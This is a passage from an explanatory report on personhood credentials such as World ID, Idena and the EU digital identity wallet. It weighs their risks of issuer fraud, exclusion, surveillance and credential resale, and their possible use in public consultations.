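Adler and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to stop large-scale deception, and someone with five accounts on a social network does little harm. In a consultation of 100 neighbours, 20 people with five credentials each could match everyone else combined. The organiser could accept only one issuer's credentials, but that issuer would then decide who may take part.

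### Power, exclusion and surveillance

An issuer could also cheat by adding invented people to its list. With 10,000 of them, it could cast 10,000 votes that pass every check, and the system's privacy protections would make the fakes hard to detect. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits for this reason. An organiser could at least compare the number of credentials issued in a town with the number of people who live there.

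Issuers can also refuse people. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents or block the hardware that people need to enrol. Others would be excluded unintentionally. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for use online. A credential that doesn't require state papers might help some of them. But if organisers get used to verified comments, officials may dismiss unverified ones as probable fakes, including those from a refugee who could not get verified.

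Critics of surveillance have a strong case even if the cryptography is perfect. People who believe officials can trace them will hold back even if they are wrong, and few can check a zero-knowledge proof for themselves. Dishonest websites could ask visitors to upload a passport "to renew their credential", and governments that issue credentials might order websites to hand over their records.

Adler and colleagues answer that the realistic alternative is worse, because institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts may start demanding full identification. This argument is persuasive for a site that would otherwise require a passport, but much less so for a neighbourhood opinion map that now requires no identification, where the credential would be a new obstacle.

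### Renting, selling and stealing credentials

Credentials raise the price of an identity, but people who need money may sell theirs cheaply. In 2023, the news site CoinDesk reported that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering World ID verifications from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another article from that year mentioned a price of $30, which Ohlhaver and colleagues treat as an allegation. These reports don't establish how many verifications were sold, and they are too old to be strong evidence about the market in 2026.

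The price of a credential is a rough measure of the protection it gives. At $30 each, credentials for the 8.5 million comments that contractors filed for a broadband industry coalition would have cost $255 million, instead of the $4.2 million the coalition spent, and no seller could have supplied that many unnoticed. For a small consultation, 500 credentials would cost $15,000. If people would vote as instructed for $2, about what an Idena participant could generate in a bad week, 500 votes would cost $1,000, and nobody would have to sell a credential.

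Regular checks work against sales and theft, since the buyer or thief can't produce the original holder's face or iris. They do little against renting, because the holder can come back for every check. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore regard sales of World ID accounts as an early stage. In Idena, renting became the best option for operators after the designers made selling unattractive.

### World ID in late 2026

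World ID is the largest of these systems. It launched in July 2023 as part of a project called Worldcoin, which was renamed World in October 2024. People look into an Orb, a device that photographs their irises, and receive a credential if they have not enrolled before. Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, when Idena and Proof of Humanity each had thousands of members.

According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), the app now manages three types of proof, but one of them, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb. An organiser who wants one vote per person would have to ask for that type. Someone in a country without Orbs can download the app but can't get the proof, so the number of countries is a poor guide to who could take part in such a consultation.

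World also pays people to enrol. Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (2026) states that people with an Orb-verified ID can claim the project's tokens repeatedly where the scheme is available. Idena's operators were after the same kind of payment. The World Foundation runs the system, although it plans to share control more widely. Since April 2026, the software has been able to charge applications that use World ID, but by October 6 the foundation had not announced that it had turned on the fees. If it turns them on, a city that relies on World ID might have to pay a private issuer when it consults its residents.

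Data protection authorities have objected to the scans. Spain's regulator ordered a temporary stop in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator told the company to stop paying people for iris scans because payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some other restrictions had not lasted. Like the lesson of Idena, Brazil's objection concerns what people with little money will agree to for a small payment.

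World's latest partnerships are mostly commercial. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that combine checks for a live person, cryptographic credentials and a way to verify AI agents. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* reports that people on a Zoom call can now display a blue badge if they are the Orb-verified human connected to their account.

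The badge could help online assemblies like Taiwan's, where the organisers relied on people being present in small groups. It would make it harder to send an AI-generated video in a participant's place. It would not stop a real person from reading out someone else's words. A badge tied to a named account also gives up the anonymity that the credential was meant to provide.

### The EU digital identity wallet

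Most Europeans may get their first anonymous credential from a government. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 gave each member state until the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores official documents and lets people prove single facts from them, such as being over 18. Using the wallet is voluntary. Adler and colleagues list the wallet among the projects that share their aims.

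It is easier to prove that a participant is a resident than to prove that they have taken part only once. A simple way to keep websites from recognising a visitor is to give each wallet many single-use certificates, so that no two websites see the same one. But if a resident can use a new certificate on each visit, the organiser can't tell two residents from one who comes back. To make repeat visits detectable, the wallet would also have to produce a fixed tag for each consultation. Single-use certificates don't fully protect privacy either, because an issuer that keeps copies could work with a website to identify the visitor.

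If member states add such tags, a city could hold an anonymous vote without buying scanners or building a login system, though the usual objections to state identity checks would still apply.

### Use in consultations

Adler and colleagues urge governments to promote the credentials in public comment processes, where they expect people to become familiar with them and see their value. The credentials have been little used this way so far. The DECODE petitions on Decidim, which combined an eligibility check with anonymity, came close to this use. Idena's members made real decisions by voting on changes to their own software, but they had joined for the tokens or the technology.

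An organiser can try credentials without excluding people who lack them. Adler and colleagues suggest that websites could label verified accounts or let users filter out the rest. In a consultation, the organiser could accept every contribution and publish separate counts for all accounts and for verified people. A rulemaking agency could continue to weigh arguments from unverified commenters.
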